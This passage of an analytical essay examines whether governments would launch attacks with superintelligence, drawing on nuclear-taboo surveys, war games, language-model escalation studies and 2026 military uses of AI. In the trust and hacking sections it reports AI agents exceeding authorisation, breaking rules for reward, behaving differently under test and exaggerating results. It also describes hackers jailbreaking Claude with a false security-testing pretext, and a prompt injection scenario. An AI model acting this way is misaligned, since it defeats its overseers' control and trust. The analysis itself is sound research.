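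Bostrom also describes mistrust among the people planning a takeover. He imagines 100 people who could seize power together, of whom 60 could then shut out the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could shut out the other 25, and perhaps 20 of those 35 could shut out the other 15. Anyone in the original group may therefore prefer to keep the existing rules, since he can't be sure of ending up among the last 20. Generals and party officials who helped their leader disarm other countries would have the same worry, because he could turn the same system on them. This obstacle would remain if the superintelligence only gave advice, but would largely disappear if it could do the generals' work.

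The last restraint on the list is the cost of a takeover, which better technology could greatly reduce. Superintelligence would weaken moral rules less than any of the other restraints, so it matters how firmly leaders and citizens hold to those rules.

### The nuclear taboo

The best-studied rule of this kind is the nuclear taboo, the claimed norm that using nuclear weapons is unthinkable, whatever their military value. No state has used one in war since 1945, even in wars that nuclear powers lost, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because neither North Vietnam nor the Afghan rebels had nuclear weapons, although North Vietnam had allies that did. Nina Tannenwald argues that people came to put nuclear weapons in a separate category. She told Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* that the most important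 restraint today is that people think of them "as different from conventional weapons".

A taboo should work differently from a calculation. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that someone who holds a taboo doesn't easily change his mind about what is wrong when the benefits and drawbacks change. Historians find it hard to check whether a taboo restrained officials, because officials often had practical reasons for restraint as well. The 1991 Gulf War, one of Tannenwald's cases, is an example. Colin Powell, then the top American military officer, recalled that the defence secretary asked him to study nuclear options against Iraq's army. The study found that seriously damaging a single division in the desert would take a considerable number of weapons. The weapons would have been of little use, but Powell also didn't want the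 study to exist, so he had it destroyed after showing it to the secretary.

### What the experiments found

Survey experiments can separate the two motives by changing how useful a nuclear weapon would be and leaving everything else the same. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) did this with about 750 Americans, who read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack it with either conventional or nuclear weapons, and either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. About one in five respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and the conventional one 45%.

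If respondents had held a taboo, the difference in effectiveness would have mattered much less. Press and colleagues also found that opponents of nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. This fear would do little to restrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage, because its rivals would be too weak to follow its example.

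*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports a July 2015 survey that presented a representative sample of Americans with Truman's 1945 choice, with Iran in place of Japan. Respondents read a story, described in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons*, in which Iran answered American sanctions by attacking an aircraft carrier and killing 2,403 people, the same number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States could then invade Iran, likely losing 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city to shock the government into surrender.

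According to Stanford News (2017), 60% of respondents would have approved of a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid the invasion. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that approval was about the same when the strike would kill 100,000. Fewer people preferred the nuclear strike, about 56% at 100,000 deaths and about 48% at 2 million. When the alternative to invading was conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000 people, about two-thirds preferred the bombing, so some respondents objected to nuclear weapons in particular, but they were a minority. Adding an equally effective diplomatic settlement as an option reduced support for the nuclear strike, although about four in ten still preferred it.

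Older people, Republicans and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to favour the nuclear strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), based on experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, also finds the strongest effects among people with punitive attitudes. It attributes much of the support for nuclear strikes to ordinary habits of thought. One is psychic numbing, in which people's concern doesn't keep pace with the number of deaths. This may be why 2 million deaths reduced support so little in the Iranian story. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the expected deaths of American soldiers rose. A superintelligent weapon that put no soldiers at risk would therefore remove one of the main reasons Americans give for using nuclear weapons, which is to save soldiers' lives. It would also remove one of their main reasons for avoiding war.

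Research outside the United States suggests that Americans are not unique in lacking a firm taboo against using nuclear weapons. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino's *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) reported experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel and did not find such a taboo in any of them. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco's *From Moscow with a Mushroom Cloud?* (2023) found low support among Russians for using nuclear weapons in an imagined war with NATO. This doesn't show that Russia's government is more restrained, since the Russian public had little influence over the invasion of Ukraine. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States has made no such promise, but China could break its pledge in a crisis.

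These experiments may exaggerate people's willingness to use nuclear weapons. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the experiments rely on invented stories, without the political stakes and context of a real decision. A respondent who chooses a bomb in an online survey knows that nobody will die. The stories also tend to leave out many of the options a president would have. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a critical essay on this research, accepts that the surveys have produced an impressive body of evidence. But it argues that problems in the underlying theory limit what the surveys can explain about why states have not used nuclear weapons.

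The Syrian and Iranian stories also begin with an enemy attack on the United States. They suggest that many people would set moral rules aside once a war had begun, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people would support starting one. In Tomz and Weeks's survey, which is closer to that question, about half of Americans supported bombing an autocracy that was only building a nuclear weapon.

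### From citizens to leaders

Surveys of citizens are better evidence of what the public would tolerate from a president than of what a president would do. *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, reports Sagan and Valentino's conclusion that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use in wartime. A president could still hold back for other reasons. He would have hours or days of advice from lawyers, generals and allied governments, and he would be remembered as responsible for the deaths. Those pressures might make him more careful than a survey respondent, while fear of losing a war might make him less so.

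The surveys don't refute Tannenwald, because her evidence came from officials rather than the public. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* calls the experiments a "second wave" of research, which moved from the history of elites to the opinions of ordinary people. CISAC also reports that Americans' views shift with the arguments they see in the press. A leader who wanted to attack could supply such arguments and use a superintelligence to help write them.

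A norm against nuclear weapons might not cover superintelligence. Tannenwald argues that nuclear weapons are taboo because people see a clear line between them and everything else. No such line exists for AI, because the same system might write software, design medicines and break into a rival's command network. States already hack one another in peacetime, so each new operation would look like a slightly larger version of something familiar. If people object mainly to mass killing, they may accept a guided nuclear weapon with a small explosion that kills few civilians, and they could see an attack that only switched off computers as almost harmless.

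### Distrust of one's own system

A leader with no moral objection to an attack might still refuse to use a superintelligence he doesn't trust. Distrust of a machine has prevented disaster before. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because he didn't fully trust the new system.

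Current AI systems give their owners reasons for similar caution. In 2026 OpenAI and others disclosed incidents in which AI agents exceeded what their operators had authorised. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company, during a test of their hacking ability. Rendall and colleagues cite this and other incident reports as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules when doing so earns a reward. These systems are far from superintelligent, and developers may have fixed the faults by the time anyone could attack with a superintelligence. But a government planning an attack would need the system to stay within its orders on the first attempt, in conditions that no test had fully reproduced.

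An AI that exceeded its orders during an attack could harm the state that launched it. Suppose a government told its AI to disable a rival's data centres and nothing else. If the AI also broke into the rival's nuclear command network, perhaps because that made the task easier, the rival might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming and launch its missiles. The attack could also spread to the attacker's own computers. In June 2017, malware known as NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on the Russian military, escaped from Ukraine and damaged companies around the world, including Russia's state oil company, Rosneft. Unlike NotPetya, which only copied itself from one computer to another, a superintelligence might also find new ways in and resist attempts to remove it.

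To carry out an attack, the government would have to give its system access to weapons and networks, and probably remove safeguards against harmful acts. If the system had goals of its own, it could use that access against its owner. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people and a superintelligence might then face a security dilemma, in which each feared that the other would strike first. Even a loyal system could be dangerous if the rival tricked it, since current models are vulnerable to manipulation. Testing may not show whether a system is safe, because leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

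Even a small chance of losing control of a superintelligence could outweigh a large benefit from victory. If a leader thinks there is a 5% chance that the system escapes control, and that this would be 20 times as bad as victory would be good, the expected loss equals the full benefit of victory. He should then refuse to attack even if victory is otherwise certain. Many leaders would put the chance lower or not think about it at all. AI researchers also disagree about the risk. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 40% of them saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

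Distrust of superintelligence is an unreliable restraint because it can also encourage attacks. A government that thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable has a reason not to use its own, but an equally strong reason to destroy its rival's, with ordinary weapons if necessary. Distrust can also fade. A system that works well for two years will look trustworthy even if it isn't, and Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in controlling AI could make governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have made them complacent about deterrence. A race would leave less time to consider doubts. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and loss of control as high in an American national project to dominate AI, and they list breaking international norms among its drawbacks.

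### The least hesitant state

If several states have superintelligence, the world's safety depends more on the least restrained state than on how restrained most of them are. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a version of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse arises when several people or groups can each take an action alone, and each judges separately whether it would do good. Some will overestimate its value by chance, and because only one has to act, whoever overestimates it most decides for everyone, even if they all mean well.

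Suppose that an attack to stop a dangerous AI project would do more harm than good, and that each government able to attack has a 16% chance of misjudging this badly enough to do so. If three governments can attack and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. With five, it is about 58%.

Restraint is more likely to fail when states have repeated opportunities to attack. If each of three states has an independent 10% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of no attack in five years is 0.9^15, or about 21%, so the chance of at least one attack is about 79%. The table shows what happens when the states differ.

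| Yearly chance of attack by each of three states | Chance of at least one attack in five years |
|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 79% |
| 10%, 1%, 1% | 47% |
| 10%, 0%, 0% | 41% |
| 5%, 1%, 1% | 30% |
| 1%, 1%, 1% | 14% |

If one of three states is much rasher than the other two, making the two cautious states perfectly peaceful lowers the risk only from 47% to 41%. Halving the rash state's yearly chance of attacking lowers it from 47% to 30%. Diplomats would therefore reduce the risk more by working on the state most likely to attack than by persuading states that are already reluctant.

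The assumption that the three states decide independently is doubtful. A crisis over Taiwan could make the United States and China more likely to attack at the same time, and states using similar AI might all make the same mistake. If the three states would always attack in the same years, the five-year risk would fall from 79% to 41%, although any attack would then involve all of them. If one state's decision to attack always prevented the others from attacking that year, the risk would rise to 83%. A state could also attack first because it believed another was about to attack.

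Constant odds are also unrealistic. A state about to lose its lead would be more dangerous than it had been a year earlier, and the risk might almost disappear once every side could retaliate. The odds are also guesses. Suppose the yearly chance of attacking is either 1% for all three states or 19% for all three, and the two cases are equally likely. The average is still 10%, but the five-year risk falls to 55%, because the states are fairly peaceful in one of the two cases.

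The 10% figure is only an illustration, and it is much too high for nuclear attack. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since August 1949. If the combined chance that any of them would use one in war had been 10% a year, the odds of reaching late 2026 without a nuclear attack would have been about one in 3,000. But 10% may be too low for covert sabotage. The formula's result can therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on the kind of attack.

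Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that someone who could act alone should take into account that others in the same position have chosen not to. Rival governments are unlikely to defer to one another, but a single government could apply a similar idea by requiring several people to approve an attack. If three officials each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance of all three doing so would be 1 in 1,000. Superintelligence could undermine this safeguard, even with the rules unchanged, if all three relied on the same AI adviser. They would probably all be wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken attack could be close to 10% again.

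### Reassurance or time

One state's restraint can make other states less likely to attack, but only if they notice it and believe it is deliberate. In September 1991, without waiting for a treaty, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and destroy many of them. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts. Both governments had given up real weapons, and relations between them were already improving.

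Restraint had failed earlier with biological weapons. President Nixon gave up America's in 1969, and three years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. American restraint didn't reassure Soviet leaders enough to make them stop, and some Soviet officials assumed the United States was cheating too. Biological weapons were easier to hide than missiles at known bases, and AI software would be even easier to hide.

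Promises reassure rivals even less than restraint they can't see. Bostrom recounts that at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, President Reagan offered to share the missile defence technology the United States was developing. Gorbachev didn't believe him, because the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows. An American or Chinese promise to share superintelligence would raise the same doubts.

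How much a rival can learn from the leading state's restraint depends on how likely an aggressive state would have been to attack. Suppose the rival thinks the leader is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive. If an aggressive state would have a 40% chance of attacking each year, then after three peaceful years the rival should put the chance that the leader is peaceful at about 82%. But if an aggressive state would have only a 5% chance of attacking each year, perhaps because it was still building weapons, the estimate should be only about 54%. The rival can't see inside the leader's laboratories, so it may not know which case applies, and it may use those three years to build its own superintelligence whether or not the leader's restraint was sincere.

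Giving a rival time doesn't always endanger the state that holds back. The Soviet Union used the years of the American monopoly to build its own bomb, and the two countries later deterred each other for four decades without a direct war. A rival that used the time to protect its submarines and command networks would have less reason to fear a first strike, and so less reason to launch one. But if it used the time to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the first state's safety would depend on whether the rival was equally reluctant to attack.

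## What do war games and simulations show about the choice?

War games can put people in a position similar to that of a government deciding whether to attack with superintelligence, which nobody can observe directly. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly used declassified records of war games that American planners ran during the Cold War, and found that the officials and experts who played were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Surveys of ordinary Americans have found much less reluctance. Games about advanced AI are newer, and their organisers have published much less about what the players did.

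### People playing governments

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, the game closest to this question. It is about whether the United States or China would attack the other's AI industry, by hacking or military force, to secure a lead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first. RAND designed it to study what leads to such attacks and how beliefs about the pace of AI change the risks that players take. RAND describes the results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so we can't use them to estimate how often a real government would attack. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) covers an earlier game about national leaders who must integrate AGI into their economies and armed forces while competing with other states.

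RAND also runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council, and recommend what the president should do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one exercise. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted the government's support.

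Players who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could have carried out only by bypassing its normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI endangering humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. By contrast, in the simplest version of Root's formal model, the two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring more growth.

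The exercise supports Burdette and Demelash's view that attacks are most likely when leaders expect a decisive advantage from being first. The support is modest because the exercise did not assign these beliefs at random, so players who already wanted to confront China may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. A "more aggressive" response can also stop well short of an attack.

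In other RAND exercises, the organisers decide who attacks. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games in which China stirs up American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players, some of them former federal officials, respond for the United States. The games are therefore not evidence that China would attack, but they do suggest why a state might find subversion tempting, because players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference and to identify the attacker in time to respond.

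### Games linked to AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario in which AI systems that improve themselves become superhuman by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, which created it, also runs tabletop exercises based on it. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes one in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. It had about a dozen players, including an American president, his chief of staff and one person representing everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll gave it goals that put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

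Most of the published results are anecdotes from players. One player took part in two versions of a game. In the first, a competent American government that was alarmed about AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the competent and alarmed government, and the AIs won easily. The player thought China had much less leverage than the United States, but with only one game of each kind, the different outcomes could be luck.

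A player's account of another tabletop game about AI describes an open attack. Alphabet, Google's parent company, seemed close to AGI and had broken a US-sponsored international agreement. China, which was far ahead in hacking, launched cyberattacks and struck Alphabet's California headquarters with conventional weapons. The Chinese side had an advantage that it was about to lose, which is when the bargaining model predicts a preventive attack. This is only one game, though, and the players may simply have enjoyed a dramatic ending.

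### Language models playing leaders

Researchers can run a language model through the same crisis hundreds of times, which would be impractical with a group of officials. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models tended to be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected their choices. Companies have since replaced all of those models.

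Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer language models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to represent accidents.

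The table shows how often each model reached each level, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a side only 14 times, so the first column represents 12, 11 and 9 cases, and the differences could easily be chance. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened when the simulation added an accident to a choice that was already extreme. Gemini chose its all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

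No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. As in the studies of real nuclear threats, threats seldom made the other side comply. They more often led it to escalate.

Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons for one of the six sides it played without a deadline and for all eight it played with one. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, although Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different stories. If the pattern is real, it is worrying because an intelligence explosion would also give the trailing state a deadline. The models' written reasoning also refers to loss of position. In one game, Claude announced a minor nuclear show of force and then threatened a strategic strike. Its written reasoning was that a declining power couldn't accept its rival's gains.

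### The wording and the menu

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models at a much larger scale and found far less nuclear use. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 invented situations, varied the country and the wording, and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Half the situations were crises in which the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and use together made up 8% of answers from ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, and 23% from GLM, another Chinese model.

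GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of model can't explain the gap. Part of the explanation is that a longer game offers more chances to use a weapon. Games without a deadline averaged 22 turns, and a 2% chance on each turn would lead to at least one use in about 36% of games that long. GPT-5.2 used one in only one game in six, or 17%. Games with a deadline averaged 11 turns, so the same chance would lead to a use in about 20% of them, but GPT-5.2 used one in every such game. Payne's games also always produced a winner and a loser, which may have encouraged the models to escalate where a real government would settle for a draw.

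The country a model advised affected its rate of nuclear threats and use more than the wording did. Averaged over all eight models, the rate was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. China's rate was just below Britain's. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may be reasonable, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for GPT and GLM, but produced no reliable increase for the other five models. Jensen and colleagues also cite research by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

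The available options also affect what models choose. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option, and models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises. When asked about joining an arms control agreement, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. In the main test, where the only choices were to cooperate outright or refuse, GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. But more options don't always lead to more restraint, since Payne's models had eight ways to make a concession and used none.

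One set of questions is fairly close to the decision whether to launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI project. Each model had to advise a state how strongly to intervene against another country's nuclear programme, and every version described a threat to the state's survival. All eight models usually chose the middle of three levels. DeepSeek chose the most forceful level 9% of the time, more than any other model, and Claude almost never did.

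### Models as advisers

These results matter more because militaries also use AI outside games. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces used it to help choose and rank targets in the war on Iran. Every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still write the assessment that a leader reads before deciding. A leader considering an attack with superintelligence would probably depend on AI advice even more, because the AI might be the only adviser that understood the weapon.

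CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that military planners will rely on AI recommendations whose reasoning they can't inspect, but points out that such claims had not been explored much beyond the literature. Jensen and colleagues supply some evidence. When they asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who wanted a particular answer could keep asking. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in ten, five independent attempts have a 41% chance of producing at least one such recommendation.

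A model can give consistent advice without being cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent crisis advice of the eight models, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, though still only 1.9% of the time. Consulting several different models would be a better check than asking one repeatedly, since 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed on the crisis questions by more than chance would explain. Consulting several would partly address the worry that officials who share one AI adviser will all make the same mistake, but only if the state had more than one system good enough to consult, and a state with the world's first superintelligence might not.

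None of the models in these studies is close to superintelligent, and several have newer successors, so their answers are a poor forecast of what a superintelligent adviser would recommend. Jensen and colleagues also have no answers from human experts for comparison, so nobody can say whether a 10% rate of nuclear threats is high or low for these situations.

### What the players don't risk

War game players don't face the consequences of a real war, so they may be bolder than a president, who could lose cities. They may also be more cautious, if they are professionals who don't want colleagues to remember them as the person who started a war. Survey experiments have the same weakness, although war game players at least have to deal with the results of their decisions until the game ends.

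The number of games is also very small. If nobody attacked in six runs of an exercise, the true rate of attack could still be almost 40%. War on the Rocks argues that few runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in war gaming but would be unacceptable in other sciences. Combining results from different games doesn't solve the problem, because the players, umpires and rules differ.

Organisers often settle the hardest questions in advance. In the AI 2027 exercises, AI progresses at the speed set by the scenario. If the rules guarantee that a player's AI can disable every enemy missile, she doesn't face the doubt that might stop a real leader from using it. Two Moonshots was better in this respect, because players argued over whether to believe the claims about AGI and wanted the government to be able to check them quickly.

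Most war-game results remain unpublished. RAND says its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations. The centre's reports on Two Moonshots and Societal Warfare cover 13 runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers another four. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten, with 119 players, on a pandemic that starts with an AI-designed virus. These 27 runs may not be typical of the rest, and governments may run secret games of their own.

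Neither Americans nor language models are good substitutes for Chinese officials in a war game. Americans playing China can show only what Americans expect China to do. Some organisers now use AI to play the opponent instead. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game about NATO in the Arctic that tested whether AI could simulate an opponent usefully, since human experts are expensive and biased. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. But AI opponents are biased too. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia.

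### Moves nobody planned

For these reasons, a count of attacks is probably the least useful thing to take from a war game. RAND's Rich Girven presents the Day After exercises as a way to bring structured feedback to a field that is still mostly speculation. According to War on the Rocks, much of a game's value lies in how and why players reach their decisions, which the organisers can ask about afterwards. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game, players tried limited nuclear strikes, expecting the Soviet side to back down. The Soviet side retaliated, and the simulated war killed about half a billion people. The strategist Paul Bracken says the result helped discredit the idea of limited nuclear war among senior officials.

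Games about AI have also produced surprises. In the game that ended with a strike on Alphabet, a company started the crisis by breaking an agreement its own government had sponsored. Models that treat the United States and China as single players can't represent a company acting against its government. In one AI 2027 exercise, AIs with their own goals refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them. Such a refusal might stop the intelligence explosion a government was relying on for its lead.

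The CSIS exercise drew attention to targets outside the armed forces. American troops travel overseas through mostly privately owned ports, railways and airports, which officials have long warned China could sabotage by hacking (Defense One, 2026). CSIS recommends that the government map the commercial software, cloud services and AI systems that mobilisation depends on. In the last scenario Defense One describes, an attacker targeted an AI system with text written to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its safeguards. If leaders come to rely on AI advice in a crisis, a rival could try to corrupt that advice before attacking anything else.

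## What have governments done with advanced AI so far?

Governments have already used AI in attacks, though the systems were far short of superintelligence. The largest case is the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Real wars are better evidence than games of how leaders behave, but governments keep most details of their targeting secret. Much of what the public knows about AI's role comes from unnamed officials, or from companies and enemies with their own interests.

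### Targeting in Iran

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the campaign. In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), a spokesman for Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed that AI did the first screening of incoming data so that analysts could focus on verification, but he would not name the tools. People familiar with the operation said anonymously that the military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that draws on more than 150 data sources, and that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026), which relays Washington Post reporting, adds that Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets before the war, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. American forces had also used Claude in the January operation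 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but what it did there is not publicly known.

AI probably made the campaign quicker to plan, but the United States could have fought it without AI. The head of Central Command called the opening attack nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, which American planners prepared without such software. *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Money.bg, repeats a claim that about 20 people can now do targeting work that once took 2,000. That comparison comes from a 2024 Georgetown University study of army exercises, not from the Iran campaign. If 20 people had worked round the clock to check all of the first day's targets, they would have had less than half an hour for each. The real number of checkers is secret, and planners had probably prepared many of the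 targets in advance.

The war's worst known mistake may have had little to do with AI. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that an American Tomahawk missile had probably hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike killed more than 165 people, most of them girls aged seven to 12. According to Money.bg, people familiar with the inquiry blamed outdated coordinates from military intelligence, because the school had been separate from the military site next door since about 2017. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Nobody has shown publicly that AI proposed the school as a target. But software that ranks targets from old records can spread their errors quickly, and people working through a long list have less time to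 check recent satellite pictures, which in this case would have shown bright murals on the school's walls. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (Washington Institute, 2026) draws a similar lesson, that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

Within a month of going to war with Iran, the United States and Israel had hit 13,000 targets, but they had not won. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". That confusion would be far more dangerous in a disarming strike, where the number of targets missed matters more than the number destroyed. Trump and his vice-president have acknowledged that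 the war probably contributed to their party's losses in the midterm elections on 3 November. American voters did punish the government for a war that went badly, but not until eight months after it began.

### Israel, Russia and Ukraine

Israel had already used AI against Iran in June 2025. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that it helped sort large amounts of data as Israel chose people and sites to hit. Israel's use of AI in Gaza is better documented and more disputed. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The army replied that Lavender was only a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts examined each target independently.

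The known Russian examples are smaller. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that it linked, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence. The malware asked an AI model for commands to search a victim's computer and copy documents from it. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so AI added little, except perhaps making the malware harder to detect. Ukraine's military intelligence also says that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, can search for and choose targets by itself. Ukraine has recovered some of these drones, but it also has reason to exaggerate the danger.

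Most of these attackers were much stronger than their targets, but Ukraine was not when it attacked Russian airfields in June 2025. Ukraine's security service said AI helped drones continue along their planned routes after they lost contact with their pilots. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response, although the raid damaged some of its nuclear bombers. However, Ukraine hit none of Russia's missile submarines, so the raid is weak evidence about how Russia would respond to an attempt to disarm it.

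### Hacking with American AI

The clearest Chinese case involves an American model, Anthropic's Claude. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers got Claude to help by telling it that it was testing defences for a legitimate security company. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work.

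China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account. Anthropic also benefits if governments believe that its models are powerful and that China is dangerous. Still, admitting that spies had misused its product was embarrassing, which makes the basic account more credible. The operation seems to have been espionage rather than an attempt to disable anything, but hackers who can copy a government's files can often damage its systems too.

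Weaker states can use the same models. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. American forces were using Claude against Iran that same year.

There is much less public evidence of the United States or Israel hacking with AI, but that doesn't mean they do less of it. American AI companies can see what their customers do, and they are more likely to expose a foreign intelligence service than their own government's.

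### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI may also have brought the United States close to a clash with China in the spring of 2026. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026), a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated widely in the military. Troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely and found the report was false.

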